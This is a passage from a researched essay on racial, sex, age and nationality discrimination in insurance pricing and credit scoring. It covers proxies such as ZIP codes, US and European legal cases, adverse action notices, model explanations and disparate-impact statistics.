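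The settlement that followed covered about 9.1 million policies, about 4.9 million of which had premiums based on race, according to Insurance Journal's *States Ratify $213.5 Million Settlement on Discriminatory* (2000). Many of the others were included because customers had paid in more than the policy would ever pay out. Most of the policies dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and far fewer were still bringing in excess premiums. American General said that up to 350,000 customers were together overpaying roughly $500,000 a year, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Takes the Lead* (2000). That is about $1.43 per customer per year, which a customer could hardly have noticed and could have confirmed only by seeing a white policyholder's bill.

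New York ordered every life insurer in the state to report in writing whether it had discriminated, how, and when it stopped, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Insurance Department Investigates Discrimination Among Life Insurers* (2000). The state's insurance superintendent had seen no sign that companies were still charging race-based rates on new business, but could not rule out that they were doing so on old policies. The inquiry led New York Life to acknowledge four years later that it had charged Black customers more for policies sold between 1920 and 1948, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NY Life to Refund Race-Based Payments* (2004).

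Georgia's insurance commissioner, John Oxendine, led a multistate investigation of Life Insurance Company of Georgia, which denied charging Black customers more (Insurance Journal, 2000). By January 2002, regulators had completed eleven examinations of insurers. Oxendine counted about 3 million affected policies at one company, most but not all because of race. That company did not fully end its race-based rates until 2001, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators Complete 11 Race-Based Sales Exams* (2002).

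Many of these disputes ended in settlements, but the South Carolina Administrative Law Court ruled in August 2002 that the insurer Liberty had broken state law by using race-based premiums.

American General said that it had unknowingly acquired its race-priced policies when it bought Gulf Life, Independent Life and several smaller insurers. Many of its staff may well not have known, because once a premium is fixed, a company needs only the amount to send out bills. If an investigator had asked whether American General used race to set prices in 1999, the company could have honestly answered no. To find the overcharge, someone had to trace old premiums back to the rates used to set them.

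The same thing could happen with a learned model. If a lender trains it on past prices or scores that were calculated using race, or uses those numbers as inputs, race affects the result even though it isn't on the list of inputs.

### ZIP codes and part-time income at Amoco

By the mid-1970s a lender that put race on its scorecard risked a lawsuit. Regulation B generally forbade lenders even to ask an applicant's race, except for home loans. Disputes about race in credit scoring therefore usually concerned proxies for race, and the best-documented one involved petrol credit cards.

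*Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (US District Court, N.D. Georgia, 1980) gives a rare description of a working scoring system. Amoco, an oil company, issued credit cards for its filling stations. Its computer scored applicants on 38 factors, including income, occupation and postal (ZIP) code, and automatically refused anyone below the pass mark. A white woman living in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta sued after Amoco refused her a card, but she lost because of how she had tried to prove unequal effects.

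Amoco rated each ZIP code from 1 to 5 based on how often its existing customers there had fallen behind on their payments. A rating of 1 or 2 counted against an applicant, and 3 had no effect. Only one Atlanta area had a 4 and none had a 5, so the rating rarely helped applicants there. The applicant's own area was rated 1. Both sides agreed that she would have got the card with the same answers and an address rated 3 or above.

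Amoco gave low ratings to all the mostly non-white areas among the Atlanta ZIP codes beginning with 303, and to many mostly white ones. Around 70 per cent of the Black population of greater Atlanta lived in the low-rated areas, but 60 per cent of the people in those areas were white. The judge said that a ZIP code could become a "mere substitute" for race if nearly all Black residents lived in low-rated areas and nearly all white residents did not, but she did not think Atlanta's pattern was that clear.

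The Federal Trade Commission brought its own complaint against Amoco, alleging that the use of ZIP codes had in effect discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants (summarised in its annual report, Federal Trade Commission, 1980). Amoco settled and paid a penalty, so no court ruled on the allegation.

The Commission also alleged that Amoco discriminated against women by failing to treat alimony, child support, separate maintenance payments and part-time wages like other income. A lender can discriminate in this way without asking about an applicant's sex. Suppose two applicants each have $12,000 a year, one from a full-time job and the other from $7,000 in part-time wages and $5,000 in alimony. A lender that ignores alimony will score the second applicant as if she had $7,000. Regulation B does not allow a lender to discount income merely because it comes from part-time work, though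 the lender may ask how likely it is to continue. Nor may a lender discount alimony merely because it is alimony, if the applicant is likely to keep receiving it. A regulator therefore has to check how the lender calculates income as well as which factors it scores.

Another of the Commission's cases that year involved a much closer proxy. The credit union Georgia Telco allegedly refused loans to any member who expected to take leave from work, including maternity leave. Only women take maternity leave, so counting it against applicants comes close to counting their sex, even though most women applying for a loan are not about to take it. Georgia Telco agreed to stop.

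ZIP codes are a harder case because they contain information about both repayment and race, in proportions that vary from city to city. The Justice Department's settlement with the retailer Montgomery Ward banned the use of ZIP codes "or similar geographic factors" altogether (Department of Justice, 1980).

### Age, with a floor under the points

American credit law treats age differently from race and sex. Under Regulation B, a lender may give points for age if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". For a system to qualify, its builder must have compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, used accepted statistical methods and rechecked the system from time to time. A lender that relies on its staff's judgement may consider age only where it bears on a specific question, such as whether the applicant's income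 will fall at retirement before the loan is repaid.

Even a statistically sound system must not give a "negative factor or value" to being elderly, which the regulation defines as 62 or older. Suppose a lender's records justify 4 points for applicants under 30, 10 for those aged 30 to 44, 18 for those aged 45 to 61 and 14 for those aged 62 or over. The lender must still give the oldest group at least 18, because it may not score them below the most favoured younger group. It may score them higher than younger applicants, and would have to give them 22 points if its records justified 22.

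This rule is a compromise between banning the use of age and allowing it freely. The lender keeps most of age's predictive value and gives up accuracy only where using age would hurt older applicants. An examiner can check compliance in a minute by reading one row of the scorecard.

Lenders could also use separate scorecards for different ages. The Federal Reserve's official commentary on the regulation does not count it as scoring age if, for example, a lender uses one card for people in their twenties and another for everyone else. If a lender puts elderly applicants on their own card covering a narrow age range, however, it is scoring age and the floor applies.

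The floor covers only the points for age itself. On the invented scorecard from the first section, job tenure earns 5, 15 or 25 points. A retired applicant who gets 5 for having no job gets 20 fewer points than someone who has held a job for a long time, and that difference is larger than the full 18 points for age. Bank regulators evidently saw the problem, since BankersOnline lists "age and factors related to age" in credit scoring among their fair-lending concerns.

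A learned model may have no separate row for age, and being 65 may help one applicant and hurt another. An examiner could still check whether the model penalizes old age by rescoring each elderly applicant's file at a range of younger ages and looking for any that gives a better score.

### Nationality in France and other people's debts in Britain

European regulators faced similar questions under data protection law, which requires organisations to handle personal information fairly and to use only what is relevant to their purpose. In 1998 the French press and campaign groups accused lenders of rejecting applicants because of their nationality. CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected eight lenders that made up 80 per cent of the market. Until then, it had let scoring systems record whether an applicant was French, a citizen of another European Community country, or other.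 That December it told lenders to remove nationality from their scores.

The lenders said they feared that a foreign borrower might leave France before repaying. CNIL replied that they could look at how stable the applicant's residence in France was, for example by checking how long a residence permit had left to run. This seems a better measure of the risk. A Turkish citizen who has lived in Lyon for thirty years may be less likely to leave than a French graduate with a job offer in London, but a score based on nationality penalizes only the Turkish citizen.

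The banks' trade associations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which annulled the ban on 30 October 2001. According to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the court accepted that nationality was relevant to judging possible difficulties in recovering a debt. It relied partly on the fact that nationality was one of several elements in the score and that lenders were not supposed to reject anyone without reviewing the application individually. It did not require lenders to use the narrower question about residence instead. CNIL could still object if a particular lender's use of nationality was disproportionate, but it could not forbid all lenders from using it.

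The court heard the case partly because CNIL had issued a prohibition, not just advice. CNIL's more recent draft guidance on granting credit, CNIL (2025), is explicitly non-binding. Lenders may depart from it, but must then justify and document how they comply with data protection law.

The British cases concerned information about people other than the applicant. In the 1980s, credit reference agencies such as CCN searched their records by address. A lender could therefore receive records of unpaid debts and court judgments for anyone listed at the applicant's current or previous homes, and could use them in the applicant's score. In one complaint, an accountant who had sold his house in 1985 applied for a cheque guarantee card in 1988 and was refused. He then found on his file a 1987 court judgment against the man who had bought the house.

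The Data Protection Registrar, who enforced the Data Protection Act 1984, ordered CCN to stop. The company appealed, and the Data Protection Tribunal decided *CCN Systems Limited v The Data Protection Registrar* in February 1991. CCN's witnesses argued that the information helped to predict default even when nobody could explain the connection. They pointed out that age and marital status do not cause default either. They said that without the information, lenders would have to accept more people who defaulted or refuse more who would have paid.

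The Registrar's statistical expert accepted that the predictions were reasonably good for large groups, but said one person's record could not predict what another person would do. He also rejected CCN's comparison with insurance, because statistics might raise a customer's premium somewhat, while one stranger's debt could cause a customer to be refused credit entirely.

The Data Protection Tribunal agreed with CCN about the statistics but ruled against it. It separated two meanings of "relevant" that the parties had confused. The stranger's debt was relevant to whether the applicant belonged to a group in which a certain percentage would default, but it was often irrelevant to the applicant as an individual. The law's purpose was to protect individuals, so the Tribunal gave their interests the most weight. Its reasoning is close to that of *Manhart*, although the British case did not involve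 race or sex.

The Tribunal also thought the Registrar's complete ban went too far. From 1 January 1993, CCN could still supply information about another person who had lived at the address at the same time as the applicant, if that person had the same or a very similar name or if CCN reasonably believed the two were living as one family. This kept much of the useful information while excluding information about strangers. The new rule was harder to check than a complete ban on searching by address, because an inspector had to ask what CCN could reasonably believe about each household.

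Other agencies worked in similar ways. In the Data Protection Tribunal's *Equifax Europe Limited v The Data Protection Registrar*, Equifax admitted that information about unrelated people had caused applicants with borderline scores to be refused. In *Infolink Limited v The Data Protection Registrar*, a third agency argued that searches that did not need the applicant's full name made up only about one per cent of its business, but the Tribunal noted that this was still around 300,000 searches a year. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in 1980 that reports sold by the credit bureau Hooper Holmes had led to refusals because of the credit ratings of neighbours, relatives and former residents.

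A manager from Midland Bank told the Tribunal that the bank did not use this information when existing customers asked for personal loans, because it already knew enough about them, but wanted it for new applicants. An indirect input is most useful to a lender when a more direct one is missing, including when a regulator has made the lender delete the direct one.

### What happens to the points after a deletion

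Suppose a lender's officers have for years given every applicant a mark and taken 20 points off the marks of Black applicants. Half the applicants are Black, and the two groups are equally well qualified. A builder now fits a scorecard to the officers' marks. If race is an input, the scorecard takes 20 points off for Black applicants. It assigns no points for where applicants live, because area adds no information about the marks once race is included.

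The builder then deletes race and fits the card again. Of every 100 Black applicants, 80 live in area 1 and 20 in area 3, while for white applicants the numbers are reversed. Four out of five people in area 1 are therefore Black, and the officers' marks there were on average 16 points lower than they should have been. In area 3 they were 4 points lower. The new scorecard gives area 3 a 12-point advantage over area 1, although the area has no bearing on anybody's qualifications. On average, the applicants now lose:

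- Black applicants: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.6 points
- White applicants: 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points

Deleting race cut the average gap from 20 points to 7.2. But more than a third of the gap remains, and the card now also takes 16 points off a white applicant who lives in area 1.

The gap grows again as the builder adds inputs. If there are n inputs, each equally good at indicating race and unrelated to one another within each racial group, the gap that remains is

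20 × nr² ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r²)

where r is the correlation between each input and race. For the area in this example r is 0.6, which gives the 7.2 points. A learned model can draw on much weaker inputs. Suppose each is a yes-or-no fact that is true of 55 per cent of Black applicants and 45 per cent of white ones, so that r is only 0.1.

| Number of weak inputs | Gap after deleting race | Share of the original gap |
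|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 9% |
| 100 | 10.1 points | 50% |
| 300 | 15.0 points | 75% |

An investigator who examined these 300 inputs one at a time would probably clear every one, since each alone accounts for only a fifth of a point. Removing the 100 most suspicious inputs would not help much either, because the gap would still be 13.4 points.

Real inputs overlap, so the gap would usually grow more slowly than in the table. A model also needs many past decisions before it can pick up such faint patterns. But the formula only adds up the points, while a learned model can also use combinations of inputs.

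Fitting the model to repayments instead of past decisions removes the officers' prejudice from the data, but the model can still use proxies for group membership. If one group has repaid less often for reasons that none of the inputs measures, such as smaller family savings, the model will use any input that indicates membership of that group, and will give lower scores even to members who have plenty of savings. In this case the proxy does improve the predictions, as it did for CCN.

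A regulator can test for proxies for race by checking whether all the inputs together predict it, instead of searching the list for forbidden ones. The test requires a sample of applicants whose race is known. It shows only that the model could infer race, so the regulator still has to check whether the scores depend on it.

The builder can remove the effect of race more thoroughly by dropping race after fitting the scorecard instead of before. With race included in the fitting, the −20 points attach to race and the area gets zero. The lender then scores all new applicants as if they were of the same race, and in this example the gap disappears completely. If the area itself helped predict repayment, the scorecard would keep only that part of its effect. But this method requires past files that record race, and outside home loans Regulation B generally stopped American lenders from asking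 for it.

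## Requiring lenders to explain each refusal

The woman who sued Amoco over its ZIP code ratings learned from a legally required notice that her address had counted against her. An American lender that refuses someone credit must send this adverse action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them. Amoco listed three reasons: her level of income, her type of bank references and "our credit experience in your immediate geographical area". She based her race claim on the third and also argued that the other two were false, misleading or too vague.

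In November 1979, the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia refused to dismiss either claim. It also ruled that a white applicant could sue over a rule that allegedly discriminated against Black people, because the law protects "any applicant" whom the discrimination harms. A proxy such as an address also affects people outside the group it stands for, and after this ruling they too could use their refusal letters to start a case.

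### What the lender must disclose

In 1976, Congress gave applicants the right to know why a lender refused them. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it can give its reasons then or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low or that its internal policy ruled the applicant out.

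The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011, sets out the detailed rules in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repaying a loan is obscure, such as "age of automobile". According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If an applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so a reason that matches no row on the scorecard can show that an officer overrode the score.

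Lenders do not have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. They can give "length of residence" as the reason without saying that the residence was too short.

The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn what to improve and to have a chance to correct mistakes. The first of these hopes is the weakest, since a lender that refuses people because of their race is unlikely to say so in a letter. The requirement works better when somebody can compare the letter with the scorecard.

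### Vague, false and missing reasons

The Federal Trade Commission developed a case against the retailer Montgomery Ward, which the Justice Department filed on 29 May 1979. According to the Department of Justice, the complaint alleged that Ward had given refused applicants reasons that were inaccurate, misleading and not specific enough, had given reasons it never considered, and had failed to disclose factors it did score. The parties filed a consent decree the same day, so no court tested these allegations. Ward agreed, among other things, to send proper notices to refused applicants who had not received adequate reasons.

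Applicant A fell 10 points short on the invented scorecard from the first section. If the lender wrote that A had "insufficient credit references", it would make all three mistakes, because the reason is vague, the scorecard has no row for credit references, and the explanation omits the area rating.

An investigator can find such errors by comparing refusal letters with the scorecard. This doesn't require statistics or records of applicants' race, which probably helps explain why notice violations were common in early lawsuits. The Justice Department filed three credit discrimination suits in 1979, against Citizens Bank and Trust, Beneficial and Montgomery Ward, and alleged faulty or missing notices in all of them.

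The letters prompted few complaints, however. The department received complaints or other information about only 135 lenders that year, which it found worryingly few given how many violations other agencies were reporting. Beneficial alone handled about four million loan applications a year.

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how specific a lender's reason must be. Terry Fischl wanted to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. He earned about $4,000 a month and had a good credit record, but a supervisor at GMAC, General Motors' finance company, thought the record was too short and saw no sign that Fischl had kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. GMAC did not count his $564.80 monthly mortgage payment. The company wrote to him that "credit references are insufficient".

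GMAC had also relied on a credit report that contained two errors. It described one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one and recorded a store account in good standing as only an inquiry. But GMAC marked the section of its letter on outside information as inapplicable, so Fischl had to find out for himself that there was a report to correct.

The court ruled for Fischl, although the Federal Reserve's own sample form included the phrase "insufficient credit references". A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not tell from it what to improve, what to correct or whether GMAC had discriminated against him. The court held that explaining the decision later by telephone did not make the letter adequate. Fischl did not have to show that GMAC had discriminated.

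Three years later a federal court in Missouri was more lenient. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), the retailer had told Sara Higgins that her score was too low, mainly because of her delinquent credit history, "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She replied that she could not have known that the store's scoring system preferred people with checking accounts to those with only savings accounts, or that it gave credit for holding a major bank card or petrol card. The judge called it "a close question" and found the reasons adequate only because the Federal Reserve's rules seemed to allow them.

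Penney had at least named the rows of its scorecard, so an investigator would know which ones to examine. But an applicant who doesn't know which answers earn more points still has to guess what to change.

### Picking the reasons from a scorecard

A refused applicant has usually lost points on several rows, so the lender needs a way to decide which losses were the principal reasons. Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each row with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The rows where the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. The table shows this comparison for applicant A, using invented averages.

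| Factor | A's points | Average just above the pass mark | A's shortfall | Average of all applicants | A's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tenure | 15 | 17 | 2 | 20 | **5** |
| Bank accounts | 20 | 13 | −7 | 11 | −9 |
| Income | 15 | 18 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Area | 0 | 12 | **12** | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **50** | **60** | **10** | **51** | **1** |

A's biggest problem is area if the lender compares A with people who only just passed, but job tenure if it compares A with all applicants. The scorecard, A's answers and the decision are the same in both cases, and the commentary allows both methods.

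Comparing A with people who passed seems to explain the refusal better, because the shortfalls add up to the 10 points A lacked. Comparing A with all applicants accounts for only one point. It explains why A scored slightly below average, but the average applicant, with 51 points, would also have been refused.

Comparing an applicant's score with the average can also hide a proxy. Most of this lender's applicants live in low-rated areas, so the average for area is only 4 and A's score of 0 looks fairly normal. The more applicants a lender marks down for where they live, the less likely area is to be identified as the main reason for a refusal.

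In this example the difference matters only if the lender gives a single reason. If it gives two, area appears in both versions of the letter. But a learned model may have hundreds of inputs, of which the letter lists only four, so changing the baseline can remove an input from the letter.

One step up in job tenure or income would have been enough for A, so the largest shortfall is not necessarily the easiest to fix.

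### Reasons from a learned model

A learned model has no fixed number of points for each answer, so a lender cannot explain a refusal by subtracting averages row by row. Many lenders' tools instead use Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The tool starts with a reference applicant who passed, replaces that person's answers with the refused applicant's one at a time, and measures how much the score falls at each step. Because each fall can depend on which answers have already changed, the tool averages each answer's effect over every possible order.

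Suppose a model gives a score of 70 to a reference applicant who has long job tenure and lives in area 3. It gives a score of 40 to the refused applicant, who has short tenure and lives in area 1. Changing only the reference applicant's tenure to short lowers the score to 65, and changing only the area to area 1 lowers it to 60.

| Order of changes | Points lost through tenure | Points lost through area |
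|---|---|---|
| Tenure, then area | 5 | 25 |
| Area, then tenure | 20 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **12.5** | **17.5** |

The two values add up to the full difference of 30 points, and area becomes the main reason. For a model with J inputs, the points lost through input j are

Σ [ |S|! (J − |S| − 1)! ÷ J! ] × [ v(S) − v(S with j added) ]

where S is a set of inputs that have already changed, |S| is the number of inputs in it, v(S) is the score at that stage, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before j does. On an ordinary scorecard the order makes no difference, and the method gives the same shortfalls as the table for applicant A.

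Even a lender that chooses the better of the commentary's two baselines, people who passed, can change the reason for a refusal by choosing which of those people to compare the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53 per cent of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the applicant was refused mainly because of the missed payments. The researchers then limited the comparison to people who had narrowly passed with more similar records of missed payments. These people used 27 per cent of their available credit on average, and the applicant's use of credit became the main reason.

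Credit limit, balance and the percentage of credit in use depend on one another, so replacing only one of them produces an impossible combination. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat the three as one input. The result also depends on whether log odds or probabilities are averaged. If a model puts the log odds of default at 0 for half of a comparison group and 4 for the other half, the average is 2. Averaging the probabilities and converting the result back to log odds gives 1.05.

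Inputs that carry the same information cause larger disagreements. If two inputs record the same missed payment, removing either one loses no information, so a method that removes one input at a time gives neither any credit. A Shapley calculation can split the credit equally between them. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that measuring how much an input reveals about default is a different task from explaining a refusal. A lender that confused the two tasks could leave the missed payment out of its refusal letter.

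Proxies for race can be left out of the stated reasons in a similar way. In the previous section's example with 300 weak inputs, each input moved a score by only half a point, so none would be likely to appear in a list of four reasons.

Lenders and regulators have no agreed test for which explanation is right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines conflicts between the standards researchers use to judge whether an explanation matches a model's actual reasoning. It warns that a lender could use an unfaithful explanation to give a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. An investigator with access to the model can at least check a stated reason by changing the input it refers to and scoring the applicant again. In the example above, moving the refused applicant to area 3 raises the score from 40 to 65, so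 area affected the score.

Language models can also write reasons themselves, with no separate calculation. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested this by giving several models two versions of real mortgage applications, one placed in a mostly minority neighbourhood and the other in a white neighbourhood. Some models cited credit history when refusing loans, although the researchers had given them no credit information. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history about equally often for both kinds of neighbourhood, but a gap appeared with every version of the instructions the researchers tried. The models named in the study include small ones from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better. A lender that copied such a reason into a letter would be citing something it had never considered, as the government accused Montgomery Ward of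 doing.

### The withdrawn American guidance

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which state how it interprets the law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender may not use a model too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that methods for explaining a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

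*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on the sample form. If a model lowers someone's score because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would need to say more than "purchasing history", for example by naming the type of shop.

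The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and lists them under *Withdrawn Guidance*. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in its Federal Register notice (2025) and said it would keep reviewing the documents. It wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting its enforcement to what the law strictly required, and said that other federal agencies and the states could do much of the same work.

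Lenders' legal duties did not change, because the circulars had not created any. The statute still requires specific reasons, a low score is still not a sufficient explanation under Regulation B, and the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. None of these rules makes an exception for machine-learning models. Other agencies can still enforce them, and refused applicants can still sue, as Fischl did. But lenders have lost the clearest official account of how the rules apply to such models, and the agency that wrote it is now less likely to check whether lenders comply.

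Some states are adding duties of their own. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them. They must also show refused customers all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes. Fischl could have spotted both errors in his credit report this way, but he would not have learned which parts of the data led to the refusal.

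### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Credit scoring firms might have avoided this duty by arguing that they only supply a number and the lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

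In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what information people must receive about automated credit assessments. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the firm had assessed her, it gave her a score indicating very good credit and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This information did not explain the refusal and seemed to contradict it.

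An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had to tell the customer more. It did not, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough. The customer went to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of answers that earned the same value. Together these would have amounted to a scorecard. The expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

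On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of their own result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Handing over a formula or describing every step in detail is not concise and understandable enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggests telling people how far different data would have led to a different result. Applicant A's lender could say that one step up in job tenure would have been enough for approval. This is more useful to A than the American notice, which need only say "job tenure", and it does not depend on an average of other applicants.

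Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company may not decide for itself to withhold information because the information is a trade secret or concerns other people. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law. This outside review may matter more for investigating bias than the explanation given to the customer, because an official can check the company's account against the formula and other people's scores.

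### What an accurate reason can leave out

Even an accurate reason can describe a proxy. Amoco truthfully told its applicant that her area had counted against her, but the letter could not show whether the area ratings discriminated by race. The CFPB's 2023 circular cautioned that a lender might describe a factor correctly and still break the law by using it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can also serve as proxies. "Rental history" would count as a specific reason, and most applicants would find it sensible.

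A single letter also cannot show an applicant how the lender treated anyone else. *Hidden in the Reasons* found its differences only by pooling the reasons for many applications. In New York, one reason came up for 51.3 per cent of the versions set in Hispanic neighbourhoods, compared with 7.7 per cent of those set in white ones.

Collecting every refusal letter would still miss some discrimination, because lenders do not send these letters to the people they accept. Suppose a lender refuses a Black applicant whose score is low mainly because of area, but a loan officer overrides the same score to accept a white applicant. The Black applicant's letter would correctly give area as the main reason and would not mention the override.

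## Proving unequal effects without records of race

Even a lender's complete files often did not show each applicant's race. The usual evidence under the effects test is a comparison of each group's acceptance rate, but Regulation B limited when lenders could ask about race, so nobody could calculate those rates directly for most loans other than home loans. The woman who sued Amoco over its ZIP code ratings lost partly for this reason. Regulators and researchers have since estimated race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates can make a gap in acceptance rates look smaller or larger than it is.

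### How Cherry lost

Cherry sued Amoco in April 1978. In November 1979, the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia let the suit go ahead, quoting a Senate report on the 1976 amendments that said courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Department of Justice, which had filed a brief opposing Amoco's attempt to end the case, told Congress that the court had accepted the effects test.

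The judge, Orinda Evans, explicitly adopted the test in June 1980, after the trial. She reasoned that without it, the law would help only in the rare case where a lender openly gave a forbidden reason. She thought that lenders, who have less personal contact with customers than employers have with staff, were more likely to discriminate without intending to. A lender might believe, perhaps unconsciously, that some group was unreliable, and choose questions that tended to screen that group out.

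Cherry could not prove any financial loss, but she had felt humiliated and had to disclose the refusal on later applications. Evans held that the court could award punitive damages anyway, so the outcome depended on the statistics.

Cherry's only witness besides herself at the two-day trial was a sociologist. Her lawyers had given him Amoco's acceptance rates for the Atlanta ZIP codes beginning with 303 that the company rated 1 or 2. He used 1970 census data to estimate the non-white percentage of each area's population, then plotted it against the acceptance rate. Amoco tended to accept a smaller percentage of applicants from areas with a higher percentage of non-white residents.

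The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found two faults in this chart. It showed the effect of all 38 factors together, so differences in income or occupation could have produced the pattern. It also described each area's residents, who were not necessarily like the people who had applied for a card. Every area chosen had a low rating, which made the first fault worse because the chart offered no comparison with areas where the rating did not harm applicants.

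Within days of Cherry's trial, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* reported that Amoco would pay a $200,000 penalty in the Federal Trade Commission's case and stop using ZIP codes to decide who got a card. Between 30,000 and 50,000 people Amoco had refused might become eligible. Six weeks after the trial, Evans ruled for Amoco and ordered Cherry to pay costs.

### What the statistics had to show

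Each group's acceptance rate is the number of its applicants whom the lender accepted, divided by the number who applied. There are two common ways to compare the rates:

ratio = Black acceptance rate ÷ white acceptance rate

difference = white acceptance rate − Black acceptance rate

Suppose a lender accepts 450 of 1,000 Black applicants and 2,400 of 4,000 white applicants. The acceptance rates are 45 and 60 per cent, so their ratio is 0.75 and the difference is 15 percentage points. The choice of measure matters more when a lender accepts nearly everyone. If the acceptance rates are 96 and 98 per cent, their ratio is 0.98, which is close to equal, but the lender refuses Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants.

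These figures would still have the first fault in Cherry's chart, because they measure the whole scoring system. To isolate the ZIP rating's effect, Amoco could have rescored all its applicants with a neutral rating of 3 and left everything else unchanged. Both sides already agreed that Cherry would have got the card with that rating. With invented results for all the applicants, the comparison might look like this.

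| | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the area ratings | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 0.75 |
| With every area rated 3 | 55% | 63% | 8 points | 0.87 |

The area ratings account for 7 of the 15 points. In a learned model, other inputs may carry the same information as the ZIP code, so neutralising the ZIP code alone could understate the effect of where people live. An investigator can still measure the total gap without understanding the model, but if a court insists on evidence about one factor, that evidence is much harder to produce.

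Amoco's computer could not supply the applicants' race. Some courts had let employees use the general population as a substitute for the people who actually applied, but Evans said that Cherry had not shown why that was reasonable here. The general population can be a poor substitute because racial groups may apply at different rates. For example, suppose an area has 8,000 Black and 2,000 white residents, and 5 per cent of the Black residents and 20 per cent of the white residents apply for a petrol card, perhaps because more of the white residents own cars. Each group would then have 400 applicants, so half the applicants would be white in an area that is 80 per cent Black.

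The true applicant pool can also hide discrimination. One question in a case against American Future Systems, still undecided in early 1980, was whether a creditor broke the law by deliberately avoiding contact with potential Black customers, for example by refusing to hire Black sales staff. A company that did this might still accept Black and white applicants at the same rate.

### Areas that were 60 per cent white

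After rejecting the chart, Evans looked at the ZIP code map herself. She concluded that there was no clear racial pattern, partly because 60 per cent of the people in the low-rated areas were white. That figure describes the racial makeup of the areas, while the effects test compares groups of people. An invented city of a million residents shows the difference.

| | Black residents | White residents | White share of the area |
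|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated areas | 160,000 | 240,000 | 60% |
| Other areas | 90,000 | 510,000 | 85% |
| Whole city | 250,000 | 750,000 | 75% |
| **Share of the group living in low-rated areas** | **64%** | **32%** | |

Most residents of the low-rated areas are white because most of the city's residents are, but a Black resident is twice as likely as a white resident to live in one.

Evans gave half of this comparison in a footnote. About 70 per cent of greater Atlanta's Black residents lived in the low-rated areas, but she did not give the matching figure for white residents. It can be worked out from her other numbers and greater Atlanta's racial make-up. If a quarter of residents were Black and the rest white, as in the invented city, about 35 per cent of white residents lived in the low-rated areas. The two groups would have been equally exposed only if greater Atlanta had been 40 per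 cent Black, the same as the low-rated areas. The 1970 census, which the sociologist had already used, could have supplied the actual percentage.

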